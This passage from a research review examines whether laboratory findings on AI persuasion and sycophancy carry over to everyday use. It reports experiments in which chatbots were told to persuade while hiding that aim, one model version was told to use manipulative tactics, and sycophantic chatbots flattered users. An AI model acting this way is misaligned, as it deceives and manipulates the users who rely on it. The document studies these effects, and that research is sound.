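| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Instructions presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants rated their belief before listing their evidence | 10.3 |
| Rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
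| AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts differed clearly from the baseline. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the ordinary conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message, and 1.4 after a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

### Which demand explanations survive

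The unrelated conversation shows that answering the same question twice isn't enough to produce the fall. It doesn't rule out Orne's broader point, because participants wouldn't expect a conversation about cats to change their views on the moon landing. Participants could also have left instead of changing their answers, and 5.1% of those in the ordinary conversation dropped out, compared with 2.4% of those with an unrelated topic. When Costello and colleagues counted everyone who left as unchanged, the ordinary conversation still lowered belief by 12.5 points more than the unrelated one.

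The chatbot version without facts is the best evidence against simple compliance. It still told people that their theory was false and tried to talk them out of it, using analogies, stories and appeals to sympathy for the people affected. The wanted answer was as obvious as in the baseline, yet belief fell only about a third as much. If people had been changing their ratings just to give the wanted answer, belief should have fallen about equally in both versions.

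A subtler kind of compliance could still explain part of the difference. Participants who want to be agreeable may see facts as a respectable reason to yield, but might feel foolish abandoning a theory because of an analogy. The version without facts also lacked sources and precise claims, so the experiment can't show which of the three mattered most.

Telling participants the AI's aim is a weaker test than it seems of whether they give the answers they think are wanted. A chatbot that rebuts someone's belief over several messages makes its purpose fairly obvious, so people in the baseline group may already have known it. The small difference between the groups' effects, 9.1 points against 10.9, shows that the effect doesn't depend on the AI seeming neutral. Costello and colleagues had only 132 people in the group told the aim, so they could reliably have detected only a difference of at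 least six or seven points. They estimated a probability of at least 97% that half or more of the baseline effect remained.

Disclosure mattered much more in another experiment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 when participants saw no label and by 13.1 when a label identified the chatbot as an AI. It rose by only 6.3 points when they also saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, which included hiding its persuasive aim.

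If participants had mainly wanted to help the persuader succeed, stating its aim more clearly should have increased the shift, but it halved it. Participants may have really resisted, or they may have seen a card exposing a manipulative chatbot and guessed that the researchers hoped they would stand firm. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The card also revealed more than Costello and colleagues' warning did, because it showed that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose, and people may resent being tricked more than being argued with. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, so they couldn't see how many people would have read the card and left.

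The altered belief measures in the conspiracy study test a different explanation for the fall in belief. Participants rated a statement that included their evidence for the theory, so they might have lowered their ratings because they conceded that a piece of that evidence was wrong, while still believing the theory. Belief fell at least as far when the statement left the evidence out.

Deference to AI seems to play a modest part in lowering belief. Across the second experiment and the two from 2024, belief fell by 2.1 points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Participants whose trust was one standard deviation below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group. Costello and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the conversation worked about as well when participants believed they were talking to a human expert.

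Persuaded participants mostly said that the AI's facts and logic had changed their minds, but this is weak evidence about whether they were trying to please, because people who want to please can adjust their explanations as easily as their ratings. The two-month follow-up in the 2024 study is better evidence, since politeness towards a chatbot should have worn off by then. Some people might still have remembered their earlier answer and repeated it to seem consistent. A lower rating also doesn't show that someone who has come to doubt a theory about vaccines is more likely to get vaccinated.

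## Likeness to everyday use, and the record of laboratory findings in the field

Even participants who answer honestly are in an unusual situation. A researcher has chosen the question and the AI, and has set aside a few minutes for the task. The table compares a typical laboratory task with everyday use of an assistant. Its last column shows how each difference is most likely to distort the AI's apparent influence on people, whether good or bad.

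| Feature | Typical laboratory task | Everyday use | Likely distortion of the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question | Researcher | User | Too large for settled beliefs |
| Consulting the AI | Assigned, or one click away | User's choice | Too large for the public, perhaps too small for people who ask |
| Own answer first | Usually recorded | Seldom written down | Too small |
| Stakes | Cents or a few dollars | From nothing to a job or friendship | Too large for important decisions |
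| Prior knowledge | Little | Varies, often little | Too large for experts |
| Feedback | None, or immediate | Often late and partial | Could go either way |
| Length of relationship | Minutes | Up to years | Unclear |
| Other sources | Few or none | Web, friends, professionals | Too large |
| The AI | Scripted or specially instructed | Commercial product | Could go either way |

### Evidence on the differences

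Cheng and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing what happens when people bring their own question. The gap between the effects of the endorsing and the disapproving AI was one and a half to three times as large for imagined conflicts as for people's own. This is consistent with people being easier to sway on questions they don't care about. But people read a single written reply about the imagined conflicts and discussed their own in a live chat, so the comparison can't separate the effect of who picked the question from the effect of the format.

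Most reliance studies ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's (20 of the 22 reviewed by Raees and Papangelis). Committing to an answer gives participants a reason to defend it. At home, people often ask an AI because they don't have an answer yet. The results of two earlier studies differ in the expected direction. Berger and colleagues' participants, who answered first, mostly ignored correct advice, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could consult the AI before answering and mostly followed it. The studies also used different tasks and AIs, so this comparison is only weak evidence that answering first reduces reliance.

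People are likely to check advice more carefully when a mistake would harm them. Raees and Papangelis contrast judging the mood of a tweet with avoiding an unprofessional email to one's boss. Experiments with small bonuses can't show how much large stakes matter. In the dictator game, used in economics, one person decides how much of a sum to share with another. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) describes one experiment in which the median offer fell from 40% to 20% when the sum rose from $10 to $100, and another that found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40. A bonus of 20 cents for a right answer may likewise be too small to reveal what someone would do with their savings.

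Prior knowledge probably matters less than critics of laboratory studies assume. About 45% of the reviewed studies used tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise, and people without expertise rely on AI more, especially when a task is complex. A study of novices will therefore overstate how far an accountant follows a chatbot's advice about accounting. But the accountant may also ask the chatbot about a rash, a subject on which they are as much a novice as the study's participants.

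People can learn whom to trust from repeated advice, but in Jones and colleagues' experiments they did so only when they found out which answers had been right. Few reliance studies follow people long enough to show whether influence grows or fades. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's influence faded within a single session, but answering ten questions with a persuader is a poor model of using an assistant for a year.

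Levitt and List point out that people in a laboratory usually can't ask friends or experts for advice. Someone whose chatbot approves of their plan to resign may still discuss it with their partner. Outside advice should weaken a chatbot's influence, unless the partner has asked a similar chatbot. None of the main AI experiments varied whether people could consult someone else.

About a third of the reliance studies used a simulated AI, which usually can't answer objections, and this seems to matter. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, a conversation persuaded at least roughly twice as many people as a one-line hint, regardless of the advisor's record. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, a single tailored message had most of the effect of a conversation, so the quality of the argument may explain much of the advantage. Studies that show only a bare answer probably understate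 the influence of a chatbot that explains its answers.

Researchers can also use a live model and control its instructions. *HARP* (Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this and records pauses and deletions while people type. These records might reveal some of the hesitation that doesn't show in final answers, although people's typing habits vary a lot. When Zhu and colleagues presented the software in July 2026, they had not begun collecting data for their first planned study.

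Experiments that control an assistant's instructions still leave out the effect of the company's design choices. Levitt and List note that, outside the laboratory, sophisticated organisations may design the setting to exploit people's weaknesses. A company that compares versions of an assistant on millions of users could find a more persuasive one than a researcher would write in a few hours, but it could also find that users dislike being pushed.

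These differences don't all distort results in the same direction, so we can't correct a laboratory effect just by shrinking it. Some may also matter more than others. *Field Experiments*, a paper on linking laboratory and everyday data, argues that for many economic games a representative environment matters more than a representative sample. If this also holds for studies of AI, paying for a sample that matches the national population may help less than letting 200 ordinary volunteers ask about their own problems.

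### People who choose to ask

An experiment that assigns people to a chatbot includes many who would never have consulted one about that question. Suppose that one person in five would discuss a quarrel with a chatbot, and that doing so would raise their feeling of being in the right by 0.30 SD. The other four would rather not, and a chatbot would raise theirs by only 0.05 SD. If everyone has to chat, the experiment finds an average effect of

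(0.30 + 4 × 0.05) / 5 = 0.10 SD.

This effect of 0.10 SD is a third of the 0.30 SD effect on people who ask. It is larger than the population effect of 0.30 / 5 = 0.06 SD, because four in five people never open the chat. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things.

The selection could also work the other way. People who consult a chatbot about a quarrel may want to hear the other side, while those who avoid it may be more likely to believe any praise it gave them. The AI experiments offer little evidence on this. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants weren't more likely to choose AI for the tasks in which it polarised them more, but that finding compares tasks rather than people. In Liu and Sinchaisri's game, a small obstacle stopped many students from looking at the advice, so even mild reluctance can separate those who ask from those who don't.

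Participants also select themselves by deciding whether to take part. Levitt and List report a study in which some sports card dealers declined to join a laboratory experiment and later unknowingly took part in a field version. They treated customers less generously than the dealers who had agreed, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In another study, students whom researchers approached during a class gave away more money than students who had volunteered. Volunteers can evidently be more or less generous than other people, so no single correction for using volunteers would suit every study.

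To measure the effect on willing users directly, researchers could ask everyone whether they wanted to discuss their question with an assistant, then give access to a random half of those who said yes. Comparing the two halves would give the 0.30 in the example above. The same comparison among those who said no would give the 0.05, as long as those offered the assistant agreed to use it.

### The case for artificial experiments

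The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that people who demand realism often misunderstand what an experiment is for. A researcher may want to know whether something can happen at all, or whether a theory correctly predicts what will happen in the laboratory. An effect that appears even in conditions that should prevent it must be powerful. Some useful experiments create conditions that don't exist anywhere else, because the causes that a theory distinguishes never occur separately in ordinary life.

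The number game fits this defence well. Batista and Griffiths wanted to know whether true but selected examples can make people surer of a false rule. Ordinary conversations can't show this, because chatbots select, flatter and make mistakes all at once. For this purpose it doesn't matter that people don't discuss number triples with ChatGPT, just as it doesn't matter for a vacuum experiment that objects seldom fall in a vacuum.

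Even a very strange task can reveal something general. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, describe a 1968 experiment in which some people learned lists of words with their heads inside an oddly shaped box full of flashing coloured lights. People remembered the words best when they learned and recalled them in the same situation. Seven years later, researchers found the same pattern in scuba divers, who recalled words learned underwater better when they were underwater again. The box looked like nothing in ordinary life, but it let researchers vary the feature that mattered, which was whether the surroundings matched.

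A realistic appearance also doesn't guarantee that a result will carry over. Anderson and colleagues observe that the same scandalous joke is funny in a locker room and embarrassing in church, so a researcher studying humour in both places would need two different jokes. Likewise, "what a thoughtful question" might please someone on their first day with a chatbot and mean nothing to someone who has read it 500 times, so a researcher who copies the exact wording may not reproduce the flattery.

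This is a good defence of the experiments, but it doesn't cover most of the claims people make about them. Marcus's claim that nearly every user is at risk requires evidence that a chatbot usually misleads people, not just that it can. Mook conceded that findings are ultimately interesting because "they help us understand everyday life". Some likeness is still necessary, because everyday chats have to meet the conditions of the number game's theory, though they needn't be as short as the game.

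### Laboratory and field effects in psychology

Psychologists have tested the old argument about realism by comparing laboratory and field results. Anderson and colleagues searched meta-analyses, which combine many studies of one topic, for those that reported the two separately. They found 38 pairs of average effects, on topics such as aggression, leadership and memory. The correlation between the laboratory and field effects was 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. They concluded that laboratory research had mostly produced true findings rather than trivial ones.

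Laboratory effects can correlate highly with field effects and still differ greatly from them in size. If a task overstated every effect fourfold, its results would still correlate perfectly with those in the field. Among the pairs of laboratory and field effects that Anderson and colleagues compared, the effect of violent media on aggression was about twice as large in the laboratory as in the field (0.87 SD against 0.42), while the link between an aggressive personality and aggressive behaviour was about half as strong in the laboratory (0.49 against 0.93).

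One pair of laboratory and field results bears on sycophancy because it concerns ingratiation, which includes flattering people to win their approval. Ingratiation improved people's evaluations of the flatterer by 0.38 SD in university studies, but the effect in field studies was −0.07 SD. This difference is a reason not to assume that flattery works the same way everywhere. It doesn't show that flattery from a chatbot fails outside the laboratory, because the studies measured opinions of the flatterer, not the flattered person's confidence in their own beliefs. People at work may also flatter the boss most when they are doing badly, which would hide a real benefit in the field data.

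Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the comparison with 217 pairs of laboratory and field effects from 82 meta-analyses and got nearly the same overall correlation, 0.71. He also counted how often an effect reversed direction between the laboratory and the field.

| | Pairs | Correlation | Changed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial-organisational psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 3% |
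| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 26% |
| Small laboratory effects | 112 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium laboratory effects | 66 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large laboratory effects | 38 | 0.83 | 3% |

Without industrial-organisational psychology, the study of people at work, the overall correlation falls to 0.55. Mitchell excluded one extreme pair from the table, and including it would lower the correlation for social psychology from 0.53 to 0.29, so that correlation isn't a firm basis for prediction.

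Converted into standard deviation (SD) units, laboratory and field effects both averaged about 0.35. But the differences between paired laboratory and field effects had an SD of about 0.37, which is larger than the average effect. Someone who assumed that laboratories always exaggerate effects would be wrong about as often as someone who assumed that their results always carry over unchanged.

The size of a laboratory effect is a better guide to whether it will hold outside the laboratory than the reputation of the discipline that studied it. Social psychologists mostly studied small effects, which partly explains their poor record. Some of the sign changes are also less worrying than they may seem, because a true effect near zero can come out slightly positive in one set of studies and slightly negative in another by chance. Mitchell's data don't show how many of the 30 sign changes arose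 this way.

The record also overstates how well a new finding is likely to hold up outside the laboratory for other reasons. Meta-analyses cover heavily studied topics, which tend to be the ones where the first results held up. They also average over dozens of studies, which removes the peculiarities of each one. A single experiment with one chatbot has neither advantage. The data also exclude effects that nobody tried to find outside the laboratory.

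### The dispute in economics

Levitt and List started a similar argument in economics, about games that seem to show how generous and fair people are. They list five things that affect behaviour and often differ between laboratory and market: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, context, the selection of participants, and stakes. In their model, a person choosing an action *a* weighs money against conscience:

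satisfaction = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*),

where *W* is the value of the money gained, *M* is the moral cost or benefit, *v* is the stakes, *n* is the strength of the social norm and *s* is the degree of scrutiny. A selfish choice costs more in conscience when somebody is watching. Since a researcher is nearly always watching, people should look nicer in experiments than they are elsewhere.

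The main example is a study of sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers who received higher offers supplied better cards, although nothing obliged them to. At a card show, buyers working for the researcher made similar offers to the dealers, who didn't know they were being studied. Higher offers there did little to improve the cards the dealers supplied, unless the buyer could check the quality and might come back. The people and the goods were the same, so the change in behaviour came from the surroundings.

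If scrutiny makes people nicer, Cheng and colleagues' participants were probably more willing to apologise in their letters than they would have been at home. That would bias the comparison between the two AIs only if scrutiny changed one group more than the other, for example by softening the letters of people whose chatbot had told them they had nothing to apologise for.

The economist Colin Camerer replied that these differences matter less than Levitt and List suggest, and that researchers can change an experiment's design when one of them is a concern. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) summarises his argument. Camerer saw no evidence that experiments built to mirror a particular setting fail to predict it. He also held that generalising to a particular setting is essential for studies meant to guide policy but irrelevant for studies of general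 principles. Kessler and Vesterlund accept much of this, but they think generalising matters for studies of general principles too, because a principle has to hold outside the laboratory to be general.

They think that the two sides were arguing about size when most experiments aim only to establish direction. Let an outcome *Y* depend on many causes:

*Y* = *f*(*X*₁, *X*₂, …, *X*ₙ).

An experiment changes one cause, *X*₁, of an outcome, *Y*, and holds the other causes fixed. The size of the effect carries over to the field only if it does not depend on the other causes and a given change in *X*₁ changes *Y* by the same amount whatever the starting level. The direction carries over if increasing *X*₁ always moves *Y* the same way and no other difference between laboratory and field reverses this. Levitt and List agree that the direction of an effect is likely to generalise.

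For AI, whether the direction of an effect holds in everyday use depends on what *X*₁ is. If it is access to an assistant, we can't assume the direction will hold, because a high enough error rate can reverse it. If *X*₁ is the share of one-sided evidence in the assistant's replies, a reversal is harder to imagine. People would have to react against evidence for their own view, perhaps because they had noticed the slant. Claims that one kind of AI behaviour is worse than another should therefore hold in everyday use more often than claims that people are worse off with AI than without it.

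Mitchell's results cast doubt on the economists' agreement about direction, since a quarter of the social psychology effects changed sign. Economists' games have also been poor at predicting which people will be generous. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, compared the same people's choices in several games with their behaviour in the field and found that the games explained that behaviour poorly. In earlier studies they reviewed, the average correlation between game and field behaviour was only 0.14. This correlation is across people, whereas Mitchell's is across effects, and a task can get the average effect right without identifying who is most affected. If AI tasks are similar, a company couldn't use the number game to identify the users most at risk from a sycophantic chatbot, even if the game correctly showed that such chatbots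 do harm on average.

In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List replied to Camerer that nobody can draw strong conclusions without more field experiments linking the laboratory to the settings of interest. That still seems right, and it applies even more to AI because none of the comparisons in this part of the record involved a chatbot.

### Nudges in journals and in government

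A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, that leaves people free to choose. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared 26 trials of nudges from academic papers with 126 trials by two American teams that test nudges for government agencies. The average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in the academic papers and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

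Both sets of trials behind this sixfold drop took place in the field, since DellaVigna and Linos excluded laboratory experiments and hypothetical choices. The main difference is that the government data include every eligible trial, while the academic data include only published ones. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much effects shrink outside the laboratory, though people sometimes cite it for that.

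The academic trials were also small, with a median of 484 people per nudge against 10,006 in government. A typical one had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points, and its estimate had to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 1.4 points, such a trial could reach significance only by overestimating it at least threefold. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial without a significant result was about a tenth as likely to be written up and published as one with a significant result. Correcting for this lowers the academic average from 8.7 points to 3.2, though with wide uncertainty.

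DellaVigna and Linos found in their working paper that such selection could explain the whole gap. In the journal version (2022), they attribute about 70% of it to selection and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often approached people in person, while government teams sent letters and emails. Government teams also reported a larger difference than academics did between their final designs and the ones they had wanted. Similarly, a company that adopts a warning or setting to reduce sycophancy may use a weaker version than the one that worked in the experiment.

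The size of the drop depends on whether the effect is measured in odds or percentage points. Academic nudges typically raised the odds of the desired behaviour by about 65%, and government ones by about 31%, so the effect on the odds only halved. The government trials started from a lower base (17% of people did the desired thing without a nudge, against 26% in the academic trials), so the same change in odds produces a smaller change in percentage points.

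DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the results. The median forecast for the government trials was 4 points, nearly three times the actual effect. Among people who worked on nudges professionally, the median was 1.95 points. Reading the published literature seems to have misled the others, and readers of published AI experiments may be making the same mistake. As far as DellaVigna and Linos could tell, none of the academic trials were preregistered, whereas several of the main AI experiments were. Preregistration protects the analysis of each study, but it doesn't stop researchers from dropping studies that found nothing.

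### A starting expectation for AI studies

In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the effect on people's sense of being in the right (about 0.6 SD) was medium on Mitchell's scale, and the effect on their willingness to repair the relationship (about 0.26 SD) was small. Mitchell's figures suggest a 94% chance that the first effect has the same direction in the field and a 77% chance that the second does.

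Those figures are for averages over many studies, so they overstate how well a single paper's result predicts the field effect. A harsher estimate halves both effects first, because effects usually shrink in replications. If the field effect then varies around the halved figure with Mitchell's standard deviation of 0.37 SD, the chances that it has the same direction as the laboratory effect fall to about 79% and 64%. The true chances are probably between the two sets of figures. Either way, the larger effect is fairly likely to keep its direction in the field, but its size there is nearly unknown. With a best guess of 0.3 SD, there is about a one in three chance that the field effect is below −0.07 SD or above 0.67 SD.

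Laboratory results on work tasks may deserve more trust than this. In Bo and colleagues' study, students repaired prediction models, which is closer to what industrial-organisational psychologists study, but only 24 students took part. Mitchell warns against judging a study by its field, because results on some topics within a single field held up outside the laboratory much better than results on others.

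An expectation this vague should give way quickly to better data. Suppose that a field trial with two groups of 200 people compares the same kinds of AI and finds an effect of 0.10 SD, with a standard error of 0.10. The weight on the trial is then

0.37² / (0.37² + 0.10²) = 0.93,

and the combined estimate is 0.93 × 0.10 + 0.07 × 0.30 = 0.11 SD. One modest trial in the right setting would count for about 13 times as much as everything the laboratory had led us to expect.

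## Trials that measure real actions or repeated use

Some trials fall between a laboratory task and ordinary use. Researchers still randomly assign people to an AI, but they ask for a real action, let people bring a real problem, or continue the study for days or weeks. Each change removes one likely reason that laboratory and field effects differ but leaves the others. Most participants still signed up for paid studies, and the researchers chose the AI and its instructions.

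### Petitions and donations

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Each experiment used eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. About four in five people discussed one of the petitions with an AI model, which had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling. Conversations lasted about seven minutes.

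Everyone then had the chance to sign. Signing meant entering a name and email address on the petition's page and agreeing to receive emails from the campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues counted only people who completed every step. They also measured whether people gave money to the organisation behind the petition. The table shows the differences from the control group:

| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
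|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed study money to the organisation, not elsewhere | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points | Not measured |
| Clicks to raise money, out of 100 | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

People in the first experiment gave only eight pence more on average, and the increase in clicking was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded from the analysis.

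Support for the petitions also rose, so a study of attitudes would have predicted the direction of these results, but it would have been a poor guide to their size. In the second experiment, support rose by only 0.15 SD, while signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. That rise is at least 0.39 SD, because the SD of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 50 percentage points. Signing therefore moved more than support, whereas critics of laboratory tasks usually worry that ratings move more easily than actions.

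Signing the petition is better evidence than a slider rating because it meant giving a campaign one's real name and email address. Still, some people may have signed to oblige the researchers, who were paying them and had just had them discuss the petition. Also, few people would spend seven minutes talking to a campaign's chatbot without being paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such engagement may be hard to get outside a paid study.

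### Why attitudes may rank AI systems badly

Researchers often compare AI models or sets of instructions by how much they change attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues tested enough versions to check whether those that change attitudes most also change actions most. Their first experiment had 15 conditions, with five AI models given three types of instructions each, and their second compared eight persuasion strategies. For every condition, they estimated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions and 0.18 across the eight strategies, and neither differed significantly from zero.

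The direction of the effects was more consistent. In the second experiment, all eight strategies raised both support and signing, though one raised support by only 0.02 SD. But supplying facts about the issue had the largest effect on attitudes and the smallest on signing.

Still, a correlation near zero across so few conditions is weak evidence that no relationship exists. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.47 to 0.55 for the correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions, and −0.60 to 0.79 for the correlation of 0.18 across eight.

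A narrow spread of effects makes a relationship harder to see. Suppose that the true effects of the 15 conditions on signing vary with an SD of 2 percentage points. Each condition had roughly 430 people, so the typical sampling error in its signing rate was up to 2.4 points. The share of the variation between estimates that reflects real differences would then be

2² / (2² + 2.4²) = 0.41.

Even if the true effects on support and signing matched perfectly, the expected correlation would be only √0.41 = 0.64, and noise in the attitude measure would lower it further.

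The second experiment had about 1,000 people per strategy and less noise. The effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points, but a test for differences between strategies gave a statistic of 22.4, compared with about 7 expected by chance. Roughly 1 − 7/22.4 = 69% of the variation was real. Noise would shrink a true correlation there by less than a fifth, but eight conditions are too few to estimate the correlation well. Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that attitudes are an excellent guide to how the strategies rank, but they can't show whether attitudes are a moderate guide or a useless one.

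Other comparisons in the same data are more convincing because they pool more people. In the first experiment, with around 2,100 people in each group, instructions to supply facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 SD, while instructions drawn at random from a large pool raised it by 0.07 SD. Signing rose by similar amounts, about 12 points with the facts and 13 with the random instructions. In both experiments, the conditions in which people said they had learned more also tended to raise support more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they did not tend to raise signing more (−0.15 and −0.16).

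One reason may be that the two outcomes changed in different people. Support rose mainly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. A study of attitudes would show little change in someone who already agrees with a cause and then acts on it.

The petition evidence complicates the earlier finding that one-sided facts explain sycophancy's effects better than flattery does. That finding came from experiments that measured beliefs and choices on unfamiliar problems. Someone already inclined to leave a partner may need encouragement more than new reasons, so flattery could matter more for such actions than the belief experiments suggest. Petitions alone can't establish this, but the possibility is a reason to measure actions separately.

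### When actions don't follow beliefs

Whether beliefs and actions change together seems to depend on the subject. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both in 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or read cards that favoured one side. Two versions of the AI had the same hidden goal, but only one had instructions to use manipulative tactics.

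On public policy, both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition. On investments, both changed beliefs and made people more willing to stake part of a bonus on their choice. On supplements, the version told to manipulate changed more people's preferences than the cards did, but neither version detectably changed how many people would see a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. Relying on a belief task would therefore have wrongly predicted a change in actions on one of the three topics.

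These actions were less real than signing was in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, because the researchers here had invented the petitions, funds and supplements, though participants didn't know this. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a British sample may be a poor guide to users elsewhere.

Counting an AI's manipulative tactics didn't reliably show which version would influence people more, either. In the policy conversations, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other, but the two versions' effects on people's policy beliefs and actions did not detectably differ. A company that tests models only by reading their replies could easily overestimate how much more manipulative replies change what people do.

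### Taking an assistant's advice home

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations about people's own problems, whereas the petition experiments used causes chosen by the researchers. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited 2,302 people from a representative British sample to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes each. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received some suggestions.

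A larger version of the trial, with 6,474 people and three AI models, found nearly the same result, according to a Japanese news report, *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下, 2026). Between 74.6% and 79.3% of people with personal problems said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of those who had talked about hobbies.

People resisted advice less in this trial than the low weights in the classic experiments would have led us to expect, but a weight and a rate of following advice measure different things. The classic experiments record a person's first estimate, so a move from 150 to 155 is clear. Someone told by a chatbot to exercise more may have half decided to do so already, and will count as following the advice after two walks. The trial also had no group that thought about a personal problem without an AI, so it can't show how many of these actions the conversation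 caused.

Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice, and they may have exaggerated to please the researchers or because they misremembered. This affects the comparison with hobbies less than the raw 75.6%, since both groups answered the same question. Even so, people may find it easier to remember, or to claim, that they followed advice about back pain than advice about a stamp collection.

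People who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report weeks later that they had done so. Measuring intentions in a short task could therefore help predict who will act, even if it can't predict how many people will.

Laboratory results would have been less helpful in predicting the effect of stakes. In this trial, the stakes of the advice had no clear relationship with whether people followed it. More than 60% followed advice that an AI grader had rated as high-stakes. This doesn't prove they were reckless, because the stakes weren't assigned at random and good advice about a serious problem is worth following. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter stopped those from reaching anyone.

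In an exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow a chatbot's advice if it had flattered them more, although an overall measure of sycophancy was not clearly related to whether they followed it. Flattery may not be the cause, because people who like praise may both elicit more of it from a chatbot and be more inclined to take its advice.

Researchers who measured how people felt only right after the conversation would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the advice helped. Luettgau and colleagues found that people who had discussed a problem at first felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), five-minute chats raised people's momentary happiness more than writing a journal did. Someone who read only that result might expect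 a lasting benefit, but Luettgau and colleagues found no sign of one from personal advice.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

One conversation can't show whether an effect builds up. The largest study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* recruited 1,400 American adults for three weeks and randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week about personal matters. They chose from 16 topics involving something possibly unwise that the person had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked these topics because uncritical approval could do harm there, so the results may overstate how much sycophancy matters across all the things people discuss with an assistant.

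The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one:

| Outcome | Difference with the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the AI as advisers | Weaker by 0.19 SD |
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact | Lower by 0.20 SD |
| Time spent with other people | No significant change |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant change |
| Intellectual humility | No significant change |
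| Certainty about one's own view | No significant change |

People still slightly preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. Neither result meets the strict threshold of p < .005 for new claims (p = .034 and .022), and the satisfaction result was exploratory, though the researchers had planned the analysis in advance.

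Most effects did not grow over the three weeks. The shift towards asking the AI appeared early and stayed about the same size. Of the measures taken after each session, only feeling understood by the AI rose over time. It rose with the neutral chatbot too, but more steeply with the sycophantic one, even though neither kept any memory of earlier conversations. People's mood and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. Three weeks is a short time to look for a slow change, but the trial showed no sign of the runaway certainty that Chandra and colleagues produced in their simulations.

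A short task would have predicted some of the three-week results. In another study by the same team, 592 people had one conversation about a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected a friend, partner or relative to need more effort to understand them (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked enough (0.26 SD). These effects were in the same direction as the three-week results and about the same size, although the outcomes aren't identical.

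Short political chats would have been a worse guide to this trial's results. Based on those chats, researchers expected the sycophantic chatbot to make people more certain, but the trial did not find this when comparing it with the neutral chatbot. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain than those who used the challenging one. This fits the single-session experiments, whose results also depended heavily on whether the comparison was with an AI that disagreed.

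### Effects that fade and effects that appear late

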